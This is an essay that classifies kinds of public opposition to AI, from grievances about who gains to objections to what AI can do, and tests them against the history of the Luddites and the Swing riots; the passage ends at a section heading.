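# Opposition to AI: objections to who gains and objections to what it can do

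## Different objections that opposition to AI combines

Opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) includes street protests, union campaigns, local fights against data centres (the buildings full of computers on which AI systems run) and broad unease among people who never protest. In October 2026, 57% of Americans polled said AI is bad for society and about two-thirds opposed building new data centres in the country, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

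People oppose AI for different reasons. Qureshi's summary of an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes a coalition of trade unions that fear for their members' jobs, social conservatives who dislike AI companions, environmental groups that campaign against data centres, and defenders of states' rights who do not want federal law to override state rules on AI. A single demonstration can also combine several objections. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes protest posters with killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use.

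Some opponents of AI object to who gains and who loses from it, while others object to what it can do. A government that shares out the profits of AI may satisfy people who object to how those profits are divided, but it won't satisfy people who think nobody should build AI.

### The kinds of objection

A *distributional grievance* is an objection to who gains from a technology or who loses by it. It would fade if the objector came to see the sharing as fair. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who has heard from hundreds of workers affected by AI, describes a typical case in *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026). Some translators' work has turned into checking machine output, and their managers have then cut their pay, arguing that checking takes less skill. A translator who would happily do the new work at the old rate has a distributional grievance.

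*Opposition to capability* is an objection to a machine being able, or being allowed, to do something. It would remain even if everyone shared the gains fairly. *Fear of dangerous AI* is one form of it. In November 2026 hundreds of people marched in London for a pause in the development of advanced AI. A share of the profits would not reassure one marcher quoted in Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, because he feared that companies would soon build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) with values that might differ from ours.

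Another form is the *objection of principle*, which holds that a use of AI is wrong however well it works. Some people think that a machine should never decide to kill, even if it made fewer mistakes than a soldier. Such objections can be narrow. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, people who objected on principle to lethal autonomy were less favourable to fully autonomous lethal weapons. But the objection did not predict their attitude to military AI in general, which the study measured with six uses, starting with non-lethal decision support.

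A *performance doubt* is an objection that a machine does a task badly, so it fades as the machine improves. Merchant raises one when he asks whether people should put up with a tool that is wrong 10% of the time. An office manager who would drop that complaint if the error rate fell to 1% has a performance doubt.

Finally, a *control grievance* is an objection to who decides how a technology is used, regardless of how the gains are divided. Merchant hears it from technology workers whose bosses order them to use AI tools. A programmer may earn the same salary as before and still resent having no say in the decision.

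### Why job loss is hard to classify

Fear of losing work does not fit neatly into any of these definitions. AI's capability is part of the cause, since an employer cannot replace a worker with software that cannot do the job. But the harm also depends on how the employer uses that capability and who bears the losses.

Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that saves a doctor time. The doctor could use that time to listen to patients and explain things more fully, or the practice's managers could give the doctor five times as many patients and fire four colleagues. The software is the same in both cases, so the job losses result from the managers' decision and the market incentives behind it. Someone who says "I am against AI because it will take my job" could therefore be objecting to what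 AI can do or to who gains from it.

Two other facts make these objections harder to tell apart. First, employers sometimes blame AI for layoffs they wanted anyway, which Merchant, citing OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, calls "AI washing". In those cases, what AI can do may not have caused the layoffs. Second, a job provides more than pay. Merchant hears from programmers who took pride in writing code and take much less in supervising a machine that writes it. Full pay would not make up for that loss, so someone who turns down money may be defending good work rather than attacking the technology.

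### The two-way test

One way to find out what someone objects to is to ask whether they would change their mind if different people gained from equally capable AI, and then whether they would if the same people gained from AI with different capabilities. A yes to the first question means they object to who gains, and a yes to the second means they object to what AI can do.

| Objection | Fairer sharing, same machine | Same sharing, different machine |
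|---|---|---|
| Distributional grievance | Fades | Stays |
| Fear of dangerous AI | Stays | Grows if the machine is more powerful, fades if it is weaker or safer |
| Objection of principle | Stays | Stays however well the machine works; fades only if the machine stops doing the task |
| Performance doubt | Stays | Fades as the machine makes fewer mistakes |
| Control grievance | Stays | Stays |

People who object to their lack of control over AI will still object if the gains are shared differently or the machine becomes more capable. Identifying this objection requires asking whether they would still object if they had a say. A question about a more capable machine also has to specify that everyone's income stays the same, because such a machine usually displaces more workers, which would change how the gains are shared.

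Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*. They showed 197 people descriptions of possible AI systems, such as an AI lawyer, an AI schoolteacher or a source of medical advice. For each system, participants said whether anyone should develop it, gave their reasons, and named a condition that would reverse their answer. The researchers separated reasons about costs and benefits from reasons that appeal to a rule, such as the view that having a machine do this work is wrong in itself. Rule-based reasons were more common when people rejected a system, which suggests that objections of principle account for part of the opposition. The study grouped job loss with over-reliance on AI under "societal impact", so we can't tell from its categories whether people worried about jobs would drop their objection if displaced workers were compensated for their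 lost income.

### A worked example

An invented call centre illustrates the test. It employs 100 people at $40,000 a year each, a payroll of $4 million. The owner installs an AI system that costs $0.5 million a year and halves the hours of human work needed, then dismisses 50 people. Together they lose $2 million a year in wages, and the owner gains $1.5 million a year after paying for the AI.

If the owner divided the whole $1.5 million saving equally among the 50 dismissed workers, each would receive $30,000 a year. That is $10,000 less than before, because a quarter of their former pay now goes to the AI supplier. The saving could therefore restore their old incomes only if each worker earned at least $10,000 a year elsewhere. If each earned exactly $10,000, nothing would remain for the owner, who would then have no financial reason to buy the system.

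Let the displaced workers find jobs at $25,000. Now there is something to bargain over:

| Yearly payment to each displaced worker | Worker's total income | Owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $25,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $15,000 | $40,000 | $750,000 |
| $22,500 | $47,500 | $375,000 |
| $30,000 | $55,000 | $0 |

A worker who rejects the first offer but accepts $15,000 objected to the loss of income. One who rejects $15,000 but accepts $22,500 wants a share of the gain as well as compensation for the loss. Both object to how the gains and losses are distributed, and they disagree only about what is fair. Acceptance is imperfect evidence, though, because a person with rent to pay may take the money and still think the machine should not be there.

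The harder case is a worker who refuses even $30,000 a year, an offer that would leave them $15,000 better off than before the AI arrived. This worker may oppose the technology itself, but they could also sensibly refuse because they doubt they will be paid. They would lose their job now in exchange for a promise of future payments, and the owner could later sell the business, go bankrupt or simply stop paying.

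Many people would probably not believe it. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, says in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026) that many Americans, judging by the last 20 years of technology, doubt they will be among the winners. The newsletter Precariat Musings, in *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, traces the distrust back four decades, saying that elites kept most of the gains from economic change over that time and now ask the public to trust them with AI. Sun, in Qureshi's summary, says that factory workers facing automation in the 20th century had unions to negotiate for them, while today's knowledge workers have no equivalent.

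The owner could test for distrust by making the offer more secure without changing its size, for example by putting ten years of payments into a trust that only the workers can draw on. If the worker now accepts, the earlier refusal was due to distrust. If not, the owner could try other changes. One is to keep all 100 people on half their old hours. If the owner still spends $4 million in total, including $0.5 million on the AI, each person would get $35,000 for half a week's work. A worker who accepts this after turning down $55,000 probably valued the job itself. The owner could also give staff a vote on which calls the AI answers, which would address a grievance about control. A worker who still objects to a machine taking calls from the recently bereaved, even with secure pay and however good the machine is, has an objection of principle.

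Real refusals can be just as hard to interpret. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed moving 50% of the stock of the big AI companies into a public fund. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) rejects the plan, arguing that AI is not "a neutral technology whose benefits need to be redistributed". Its objection is about bargaining power, though it sounds like opposition to capability. It argues that workers can demand good wages because employers need their knowledge, and that AI gives employers a cheaper way to get it. A public fund, on this view, would pay out money but leave workers just as replaceable.

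### Rival readings of the backlash

Commentators disagree about which of these objections drives the backlash. Merchant sees it mainly as a dispute over gains and control. He takes the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, as his model, and says in NPR's *Get with the times* that they were "anti-technology being used to exploit people". Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) takes the same view of AI and emphasizes who decides what the technology is for, who benefits and who loses. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang said in 2021 that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism."

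Merchant's own remarks suggest that opposition to AI is not entirely about who gains and who decides. If it were, fair sharing and a say in the decisions would end most of it. Merchant tells Bateman that, whether or not AI can perform a task, people should ask what they want machines to do in a human society. This question would remain even if the profits were divided fairly.

In *AI populism's warning shots*, published on jasmi.news in April 2026, Sun defines "AI populism" as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". People who hold it think that billionaires are forcing AI on an unwilling public to cut jobs and watch the population. Sun thinks better products will not win them over, because they do not much care whether a chatbot is useful to them or whether self-driving taxis are somewhat safer. Merchant replied a month later, in a passage that Precariat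 Musings reprints, that "AI populism" is just populism, because most people have formed no new worldview about AI and see it as one more part of a system already stacked against them.

Objections to who gains from AI and objections to what it can do are closer than they sound. Sun proposes a grand bargain that addresses the public's main fears and redistributes the gains, citing the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey's argument that people judge new technology by what it does to their incomes. This bargain could only work if many AI populists have an underlying grievance about distribution, rather than truly rejecting the whole project.

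A third group thinks the public has the economics wrong. David Friedberg, a technology investor and White House adviser, told a podcast that AI destroying jobs is "a Luddite idea that is being disproven every single day", NPR reports. David George of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz calls the AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy", according to Fortune (2026). *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), gives the fullest version of the argument. It mainly disputes a precedent that pessimists about AI often cite, the British Industrial Revolution, when wages supposedly stagnated for half a century while factory owners grew rich. ITIF replies that many economic historians find that wages rose sooner, that workers' share of income changed little between 1820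 and 1870, and that productivity at first grew too slowly to leave much new output for anyone to capture. ITIF also argues that a firm cannot keep the savings from labour-saving machinery for long, because its rivals install the same machinery and they all have to cut prices, which passes the gains to the public as cheaper goods. It adds that the opposite story, in which the rich keep everything, suits activists who want to restrain corporations.

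This reading accepts that people care about who gains, but says they are mistaken about who does. The argument about competition is half right in the call centre example. If every competing call centre buys the same AI, clients will bargain down the fees and receive much of the $1.5 million. The 50 dismissed workers will benefit only as customers, through slightly lower prices, which are no substitute for $15,000 a year. ITIF could be right about the average worker over several decades and still not have answered these workers' objection.

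The remaining possibility is that people fear the technology itself. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites a September 2026 poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That concern is unlikely to be about wages. Luccioni and LaCroix accept that the fear is widespread but regard much of it as a moral panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to the actual harm. They argue that the heads of AI companies encourage the alarm because a product that could end civilisation seems powerful and valuable, and that the fear draws attention away from harms that are already happening. Their argument depends on the danger being exaggerated, because if the companies' warnings are accurate, the fear is reasonable even if the companies profit from it.

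The same person can also feel both fear and resentment. Sun reports that the 20-year-old who threw a petrol bomb into Sam Altman's home had written about the risk of human extinction and also called AI executives psychopaths who were gambling with other people's children. Far milder combinations of the two are common. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten American adults want the government to prioritise protecting workers, and that eight in ten want it to prioritise keeping AI under human control. At least six in ten must therefore want both.

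## What the Luddites attacked and what they demanded

The Luddites, whom Merchant takes as his model, broke textile machines between 1811 and 1817, often at night and in disguise, and signed their threats with the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. In everyday speech, a Luddite is anyone who dislikes technology. The machines the original Luddites chose to break and the demands they wrote down are evidence of their motives.

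In spring 1812 three employers in different trades received threatening letters within about three weeks. The historian Adrian Randall (2006), in *'Engines of Mischief'*, sets them side by side:

| Who received it | Trade and place | What the writer demanded |
|---|---|---|
| George Rowbottom, hosier | Stocking knitting, Nottinghamshire | Give out work only at full price, and of the proper make and size |
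| Mr Smith, master cloth-dresser | Wool finishing, Yorkshire | Pull down his shearing frames by the end of the next week |
| Thomas Garside, manufacturer | Cotton, Stockport | Remove his dressing machines, which prepared yarn for steam looms, within seven days |

The letter to Rowbottom allowed him to keep all his machines if he paid properly for good work. Smith and Garside were not offered those terms, and the letter to Garside threatened the machines "Let Who Will be the Owners". By the two-way test, the letter to Rowbottom expresses a grievance about who gains, while the other two look like opposition to what the machines could do.

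All three regions were suffering from the same slump, so hardship alone can't explain the difference. In 1809 the United States had responded to Britain's blockade of Napoleon's ports by closing its own ports to British ships, which made work scarce. Poor harvests in 1810 and 1811 made food expensive.

### Nottinghamshire: an old machine and a cheap stocking

The Luddites who broke stocking frames earned their living on them. The frame, a hand-worked knitting machine, had existed for more than two hundred years when the Luddites began breaking them. Merchants called hosiers gave out work to knitters in the villages around Nottingham and paid them by the piece. Most knitters rented their frames by the week and owed the rent even when they had no work.

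Randall describes several pressures on their pay. Demand for stockings and lace was falling, and piece rates fell with it. During an earlier boom, investors from outside the trade had bought frames to rent out, which drew in more workers than the trade could now support. Some hosiers had also turned to "cut-ups", stockings cut from flat cloth knitted on a wide frame and sewn up the back, whereas traditional stockings came off the frame in their finished form. Cut-ups took less skill to make, so hosiers could give the work to women, apprentices and "colts", the trade's name for workers who had not completed the legally required seven-year apprenticeship.

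The knitters said cut-ups were shoddy and would ruin the trade's reputation. They had never objected to wide frames that made pantaloons, so their complaint was not about the frame itself. The *Nottingham Review* reported in December 1811 that men were breaking frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because the goods made on them were worthless. This was partly a doubt about how well the frames performed, but it is hard to separate from the grievance about pay, because shoddy stockings were also cheap and undercut the knitters' rates. Not everyone at the time agreed that the frames were old, and the Duke of Newcastle told the government that hosiers had a new machine that let them employ women in place of men.

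Early in 1811, some knitters got into workshops in the village of Arnold and removed the jack-wires from frames making cut-ups, which stopped the frames without wrecking them. The hosiers did not give way. On 11 March, after a crowd had gathered in Nottingham to demand work and better pay, knitters smashed frames at Arnold. Randall puts the number at 50. English Local History's *Frame Breaking in Nottingham 1811* (2026) puts it at 60 and adds that the knitters chose the frames of particular hated hosiers. Two weeks later, after many more frames had been broken, the hosiers held a public meeting and recommended paying "the OLD PRICES" for fully fashioned work.

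Randall thinks this agreement held through the summer and that frame-breaking returned in the autumn as trade worsened and hosiers made more use of wide frames. Kevin Binfield (2004), in *Luddites and Luddism*, partly blames the bad harvest for the renewed violence. The quiet summer is therefore decent but not conclusive evidence that paying the old prices prevented frame-breaking.

A Luddite song of the time, "General Ludd's Triumph", suggests that the breakers meant to spare frames whose owners paid the agreed price. In the song, honest men are safe and Ludd's anger falls only on wide frames and on "those that old prices abate". One victim at Sutton-in-Ashfield fits that description well. He made mostly cheap stockings at reduced rates and paid for much of the labour in goods instead of money.

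Other reports do not fit this account well. Richard Ryder, the Home Secretary, told the Commons that bands of about fifty men would post sentries around a village and destroy all the frames in it, according to Hansard's report of the 14 February 1812 debate. In January 1812 armed men beat a knitter named George Ball at his house near Nottingham and broke five frames there, according to a reward poster in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* The poster includes a statement from men who worked for Ball that they had never had reason to complain of him or of the hosier who employed the frames.

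Neither source is neutral. Ryder was asking Parliament for the death penalty, and Ball's men depended on him for work. The breakers in Nottinghamshire probably targeted hosiers who underpaid, though they sometimes attacked others.

### Henson's bill

The knitters also used legal means. Gravener Henson, a Nottingham lace worker, tried in 1811 to prosecute four hosiers under the Combination Acts, which were supposed to stop employers as well as workers from banding together over pay. In 1812 he and the United Committee of Framework-knitters spent more than five months lobbying for a bill against frauds and abuses in the trade. To judge by its opponents' complaints, the bill would have regulated bargains over pay and banned a type of cheap stocking, but neither measure would have removed the stocking frame.

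A Commons committee accepted in July that knitters suffered "deductions in various ways" from their pay. It still recommended cutting some of the bill's clauses on stockings, on the grounds that trade should find its own level, as Luddite Bicentenary's *The second Parliamentary report into the Framework-knitters petitions is released* (2012) records. The Lords rejected the rest of the bill in one afternoon. In the debate, transcribed in Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012), the Earl of Lauderdale argued that masters would dismiss their men in slack times rather than pay them a minimum wage. He compared the ban on cheap stockings to outlawing worsted ones in the belief that everybody would then wear silk.

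Lauderdale had found a real difficulty with the knitters' demand for a fairer share, because part of the cost would have fallen on people who could only afford a bad stocking. The Earl of Liverpool, the prime minister, replied less convincingly that Britain owed its commercial superiority to machinery. This was beside the point if the knitters were content to keep using their machines.

The bill is good evidence of what organised knitters wanted, but it is less certain that the machine-breakers wanted the same things. Historians disagree about whether Henson was a Luddite, and he later said that some Luddites had threatened his life for opposing them.

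### Yorkshire: machines that replaced a skill

Most Luddites in the West Riding of Yorkshire were croppers, who finished woollen cloth. They used hand shears weighing 40 or 50 pounds to cut the nap, the raised fibres on the surface, so that the cloth was smooth enough to sell. The gig mill raised the nap by machine, and the shearing frame cut it. Binfield says the frame could not match a good cropper's finish, but it needed much less skill to run.

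From January 1812 the croppers attacked frames in small workshops as well as large mills. In April they tried and failed to storm Rawfolds Mill, and George Mellor and other Luddites murdered William Horsfall, a mill owner.

The croppers objected to what the machine could do. But their demand may have been harsher than the knitters' simply because their position was worse. A wide frame still needed a knitter, so a hosier could keep the frame and pay the knitter properly. A shearing frame did away with most of the cropper's work, and a promise of full price was no help to a cropper who had no work. Even a cropper who cared only about his income would have had good reason to want the frame gone.

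E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) describes a proposal to tax machine-dressed cloth to support the men whom the machines displaced. The frames would have stayed, and the croppers would have received some of the money saved, as in the call centre where the owner pays dismissed staff out of the savings from AI. A cropper who would have accepted this had a distributional grievance, even if he raged about "detestable" frames. The croppers' response to such a tax could have separated the two motives, but Parliament never imposed it.

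Some people in Yorkshire wanted much more than higher pay or fewer frames. A leaflet of early 1812, which Binfield quotes, called on croppers, weavers and the general public to take up arms and overthrow the nobles and the king's ministers. An agreement about the cloth trade would not have settled this dispute over who governed the country.

### Lancashire: power looms and hungry crowds

In the cotton districts around Manchester, the Luddites mainly attacked steam-powered looms, which pushed down the pay of skilled hand weavers. Binfield has found documents, however, in which Luddites defended spinners too. The looms stood in large factories that a dozen men could not easily attack, so raids tended to involve big crowds. They often coincided with food riots.

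The burning of the mill at Westhoughton, near Bolton, reveals little about the attackers' motives. In April 1812 a crowd of weavers and mechanics gathered there to destroy its power looms. Cavalry arrived, found everything quiet and left, and the crowd then burned the mill down. The authorities hanged four people for it and transported nine to penal colonies. The looms were the obvious target, but that evening some of the rioters also went about the village demanding food and drink or money. According to an account from 1857, government spies had mixed with the workers, and the mill's own managers had encouraged the violence to trap them. Some historians think this likely, and if so, the crowd did not choose its target entirely on its own.

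The letter to Garside is better evidence. Its writers said they had intended to burn his factory but held back because the fire would have harmed other masters who occupied parts of the building. They wanted to destroy only the dressing machines and the steam looms. So they chose machines by type and did not mind who owned them, whereas in Nottinghamshire the owner and the price he paid for work mattered a great deal.

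### Bargaining by riot or defending custom

*The machine breakers*, by the historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952), describes much machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in scattered villages and had no strike funds, so they could not easily stop work together or keep desperate neighbours from taking their places. Smashing a frame stopped production whether or not everyone joined in, and it cost the owner money. Hobsbawm quotes an 1814 letter in which Nottingham's town clerk explained when this was worth doing. The knitters were on strike against a firm whose workers mostly owned their frames, and withdrawing their labour was enough to hurt it. Most other firms controlled their workers by renting frames to them. The clerk thought that breaking the frames was probably the most effective weapon against those firms.

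William Felkin's 1867 history of the hosiery trade had already called frame-breaking a way of "intimidating employers into compliance", in a passage that History of Information's *William Felkin Reports that Luddism Began with the Destruction of Stocking Frames* reproduces. Hobsbawm went further by showing how widespread the tactic had been. In 1802, Wiltshire cloth finishers burned unpopular employers' hayricks and kennels and cut down their trees, presumably to put pressure on the employers rather than because they objected to the property itself.

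Hobsbawm recognised a second kind of machine-breaking, aimed at labour-saving machines, which included the campaigns of the croppers, or cloth finishers, and the farm labourers' attacks on threshing machines in 1830. He argued that even these workers objected to the threat to their jobs, wages, freedom and dignity, and not "to the machine as such". His best evidence is that around 1800, weavers in the west of England resisted an influx of extra workers while cloth finishers nearby resisted machines, and both groups wanted to control the supply of labour. Rioters in Lancashire in 1778–80 spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed larger ones that were suitable only for factories.

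The jennies are strong evidence for Hobsbawm's explanation, because the rioters accepted the technology in one setting and rejected it in another. The evidence from the Yorkshire croppers is less clear. The machines they broke were built solely to do their work, so they could have hated the machines themselves or only the threat to their jobs. Hobsbawm's explanation is plausible for Yorkshire, but the attacks there can't confirm it.

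Thompson gives more weight to custom and rights. He wanted to rescue "the Luddite cropper" from "the enormous condescension of posterity" and argued that such men's hopes were reasonable given what they had lived through. On this reading, the Luddites were defending rules they believed protected their trades, while Parliament was giving up on enforcing them.

The knitters provide a good deal of support for this. They appealed to a charter that Charles II had granted their trade in 1663. They believed it allowed only properly made stockings, and it authorised the destruction of frames that made fraudulent goods, so a man breaking a frame could think he was enforcing the law. Binfield explains that in a declaration of January 1812 they treated the charter as overruling an Act of Parliament against frame-breaking. Their faith in the charter had some basis, because the knitters' company had won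 a case as recently as 1808 against a man who set up in business without being a member.

The croppers had a weaker claim. A law from the reign of Edward VI had banned the gig mill, but Parliament repealed it in 1809, less than three years before the attacks began. A cropper could well have felt cheated, and his grievance would have been about control as much as money, because his employer could now decide something that the law had once settled in the cropper's favour. But the ban covered gig mills, and the letter to Smith was about shearing frames, so custom helps explain why the croppers felt wronged but doesn't explain all of their targets.

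Both historians also have to account for how few people took part. According to Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, active Luddites never numbered more than the low thousands, when textiles employed as many as a million people. The article describes them as mainly skilled men whose trades had once been legally protected, and argues that far more people stood to gain from cheap cloth than to lose by it.

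The small number of Luddites does little to weaken Hobsbawm's theory, since a few men with hammers could put pressure on a hosier on behalf of a whole village. Hobsbawm thought resistance to new machines was "surprisingly weak". The small number is a stronger objection to the view that the Luddites represented the working class. Hobsbawm answers that the public sympathised with them, since nobody in Nottinghamshire informed on a Luddite although many small masters must have known who they were. But a local MP, Colonel Eyre, told the Commons that threatening letters kept witnesses quiet. People probably stayed silent out of both sympathy and fear.

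### The 1812 Act

The government sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry to Nottingham within a month of the November outbreak. Ryder told the Commons that no local disturbance had ever needed so many troops. By Hobsbawm's figure, 12,000 troops eventually faced the Luddites, more than Wellington took to fight the French in the Peninsula in 1808.

Ryder then proposed making it a capital crime to break a stocking frame, which already carried up to 14 years' transportation. Opponents pointed out that nobody had yet been convicted under the existing law because nobody would give evidence, and that witnesses would be even more reluctant if a neighbour might hang. The poet Lord Byron used his first speech in the Lords to attack the bill. According to Hansard's report of 27 February 1812, he blamed the frame-breaking on hunger, the war, and frames that let "one man" do "the work of many".

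Ministers did not agree on what the knitters were angry about. Ryder thought the trouble came from disputes between masters and workmen after a collapse in trade. The Lord Chancellor told the Lords it came from a mistaken belief that better machinery harmed the men who used it. Sir Samuel Romilly, an opposition MP and legal reformer, wanted a committee to find out whether the riots came from anger at ill-treatment by the masters or "from a determination to destroy machinery", according to Hansard's *Frame Work Bill*. Parliament passed the bill without an inquiry, and it became law on 20 March.

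The Act, which was due to expire in 1814, made it a capital crime to destroy stocking or lace frames. Judges seem never to have used it to sentence anyone to death. Some 60 or 70 Luddites were hanged while it was in force, but under older laws. Parliament then reduced the maximum penalty to transportation for life, but restored the death penalty in 1817.

The Luddite attacks died down after the government lifted the trade restrictions, food became cheaper and some employers made concessions. Binfield thinks this is a sign that machinery was not the main cause of Luddism. But the government was also using soldiers and spies, and it executed Mellor and other Yorkshire Luddites in January 1813, so the croppers may have stopped either because they were less hungry or because the government had defeated them.

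The best evidence of what the Luddites objected to comes from cases where they treated similar machines differently. Knitters who tolerated a wide frame making pantaloons but smashed one making stockings were not objecting to wide frames. Where breakers destroyed every machine of one type, whoever owned it, they were not pursuing a private feud with a single employer, but money might still have settled the dispute.

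Letters provide some of the missing evidence about what the Luddites wanted, although anyone could sign himself Ludd. In May 1812 a Gloucestershire clothier received a letter that demanded higher wages, threatened to burn any building with shearing frames in it and promised to shoot farmers who charged too much for grain. The writer turned out to be a 15-year-old employee. Nobody offered the croppers secure compensation with the frames still running. Their answer to such an offer would have shown whether they objected to the frames themselves or to losing income.

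## Why threshing machines caused riots in some English parishes and not others

Less than twenty years after the Luddite attacks began, farm labourers attacked threshing machines. The machines had spread both to places near growing towns and to places where labourers had little but farm work to live on. If labourers objected to the machine itself, they should have objected in both kinds of place. If they objected to losing income, there should have been more unrest where other income was hard to find.

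The unrest began in Kent in August 1830 and continued into 1832. Labourers and village craftsmen broke machines, burned barns and haystacks, and gathered to demand better pay. Historians call these the Captain Swing riots, after an invented leader whose name appeared on threatening letters. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) counts more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties and compares parishes, the small districts that ran local affairs, to measure how much threshing machines contributed to the unrest.

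### What threshing was worth

Threshing loosens grain from its husks. Men did it by hand in barns, beating the crop with a jointed stick called a flail. The work provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. Caprettini and Voth quote a Canterbury landowner whose parish had no machines. Its 23 barns gave at least fifteen men threshing work until May.

A horse-driven threshing machine raised each worker's output about fivefold, and a water-driven one about tenfold. The historian Carl Griffin writes in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that farmers often gave the remaining work of feeding the machine to women and children, who cost less.

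The appendix to a 2019 draft of *Rage against the machines* compares winter and summer unemployment in 574 parishes. The rate averaged 5.5 percentage points higher in winter, and the gap was about two points wider for each threshing machine that the researchers could locate in a parish. That is a modest difference for a machine that supposedly took half of a man's winter earnings. But the unemployment figures come from an 1834 government inquiry, after rioters had destroyed hundreds of machines.

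Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, decades before the riots of 1830, and it spread faster after 1810 as it became cheaper and more reliable. *The Swing Riots Project*, a history by FACHRS, the society that compiled the main record of the riots, says that many farmers kept their machines when men came home from the wars with France. Labourers who had earned wages by threshing then had to ask the parish for poor relief, a payment funded by a local tax.

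Griffin points out that rioters in West Sussex were breaking threshing machines nearly 40 years after the first one arrived there. He thinks that in most such cases circumstances had changed, rather than the machine. This fits an objection to lost income better than an objection to what the machine could do. But some labourers objected from the start. In 1791 a farmer in Wimbledon installed a threshing machine and offered to thresh his neighbours' crops too. Local men foresaw the consequences and threatened to burn the machine.

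### What else the rioters demanded

The first recorded attack of 1830 took place on 24 August in the Elham Valley in Kent, where about two dozen men broke a threshing machine. They had already warned local farmers to stop using their machines, and they targeted those who refused.

As the riots spread, labourers made a wider range of demands. Around Maidstone they wanted higher wages. At Brede in Sussex they were angry about poor relief, and a crowd wheeled a relief official out of the parish. Many small farmers in the area offered to support the labourers if they helped force down tithes, the share of farm produce owed to the Church. In the wooded parts of east Hampshire, where few farmers used threshing machines, crowds destroyed two workhouses instead. Even the machine-breakers usually wanted more than an end to the machines. Griffin describes groups that went from farm to farm demanding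 better wages and relief, and often payment for the "work" of breaking the machine.

The Peel Web, a history teaching site, gives the average wage in the affected counties as 8 shillings and 4 pence a week. It puts the damage from arson at £100,000 and from breaking farm machines at £8,000. The comparison understates how much the machines mattered, because a barn full of grain could be worth far more than a machine. But the rioters had so many grievances that it's impossible to tell from their demands alone how much of the unrest was due to the threshing machine.

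### Counting machines and riots

Caprettini and Voth therefore looked at where the machines were. Nobody had kept a register, so they searched 60 regional newspapers printed between 1800 and July 1830 for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes. Most offered a farm for sale or rent and listed a machine among its assets, and one manufacturer had printed the names of his customers. The researchers added machines described in the *General Views of Agriculture*, a series of official county surveys. They took their data on riots from the FACHRS record, which draws on court papers and newspapers.

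The sample covers 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. About 5% had a recorded threshing machine, and 14% had at least one riot. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine, compared with 13.6% of those without one.

Each additional recorded threshing machine in a parish went with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish. Caprettini and Voth reached this estimate after adjusting for population density, because crowded parishes had more people to form a mob, and for distance from Elham, because nearby parishes heard about the first attacks sooner. They also adjusted for the share of people working in agriculture, the balance of men and women, and the distance to a town with a newspaper.

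Only about a quarter of those extra riots were attacks on threshing machines. The rest were fires, threatening letters and other protests, according to the draft's appendix. Perhaps the machines made labourers poorer and they retaliated against whoever they blamed. Some may also have preferred arson because they could do it alone at night.

### Why soil type helps

The adjusted figures could still be misleading. Farmers who expected trouble from their labourers might have decided not to buy machines, which would hide some of the machines' effect on rioting. An unmeasured factor, such as a harsh local landlord, might also have led to both machines and riots.

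Economists address this problem with an *instrument*, something that affects how many machines a place has but doesn't affect riots in any other way. Caprettini and Voth used clay soil as their instrument. Early threshing machines paid for themselves only on wheat, which was difficult to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Farmers on lighter land grew more wheat, so they had more reason to buy a machine. The soil was there long before the labourers' quarrels with their employers, so those quarrels can't explain this difference.

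The calculation is a division. After the adjustments, a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with no heavy soil, and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through machines, the missing machines must account for the missing riots:

0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots per machine

Comparing only parishes in the same broad region gives 6.6, so the estimate is about 6.5 extra riots for each extra machine.

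The estimate of 6.5 riots per machine is too high to take literally. The researchers found about 600 machines, which at that rate would have caused 3,900 riots, more than the total that took place. Most machines probably went unrecorded. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in an advertisement for one. If the sources missed roughly nine in ten machines everywhere, each recorded machine represents about nine real ones. With this rough correction, the effect would be closer to 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large.

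The method also assumes that soil affected riots only through threshing machines. In support of this, heavy soil was not associated with higher or lower spending on poor relief, a different mix of occupations, or more unrest before 1830. According to the draft's appendix, soil's other effects would have to explain about three-quarters of its link with riots before the machines' effect became statistically indistinguishable from zero. But 1830 had bad weather and a poor harvest, and if these hit wheat-growing parishes hardest, labourers there might have rioted more that year even without machines. Comparing parishes within the same county, where the weather was presumably similar, gives a lower but still positive estimate of 4.4.

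Riots also spread from parish to parish. *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest* (Aidt and Leon-Ablan, 2021) estimates that each extra riot led on average to about three more elsewhere. A machine in one village could therefore contribute to riots in villages without machines, which may be one reason why 13.6% of parishes without a recorded machine had unrest.

### Nearby towns and common land

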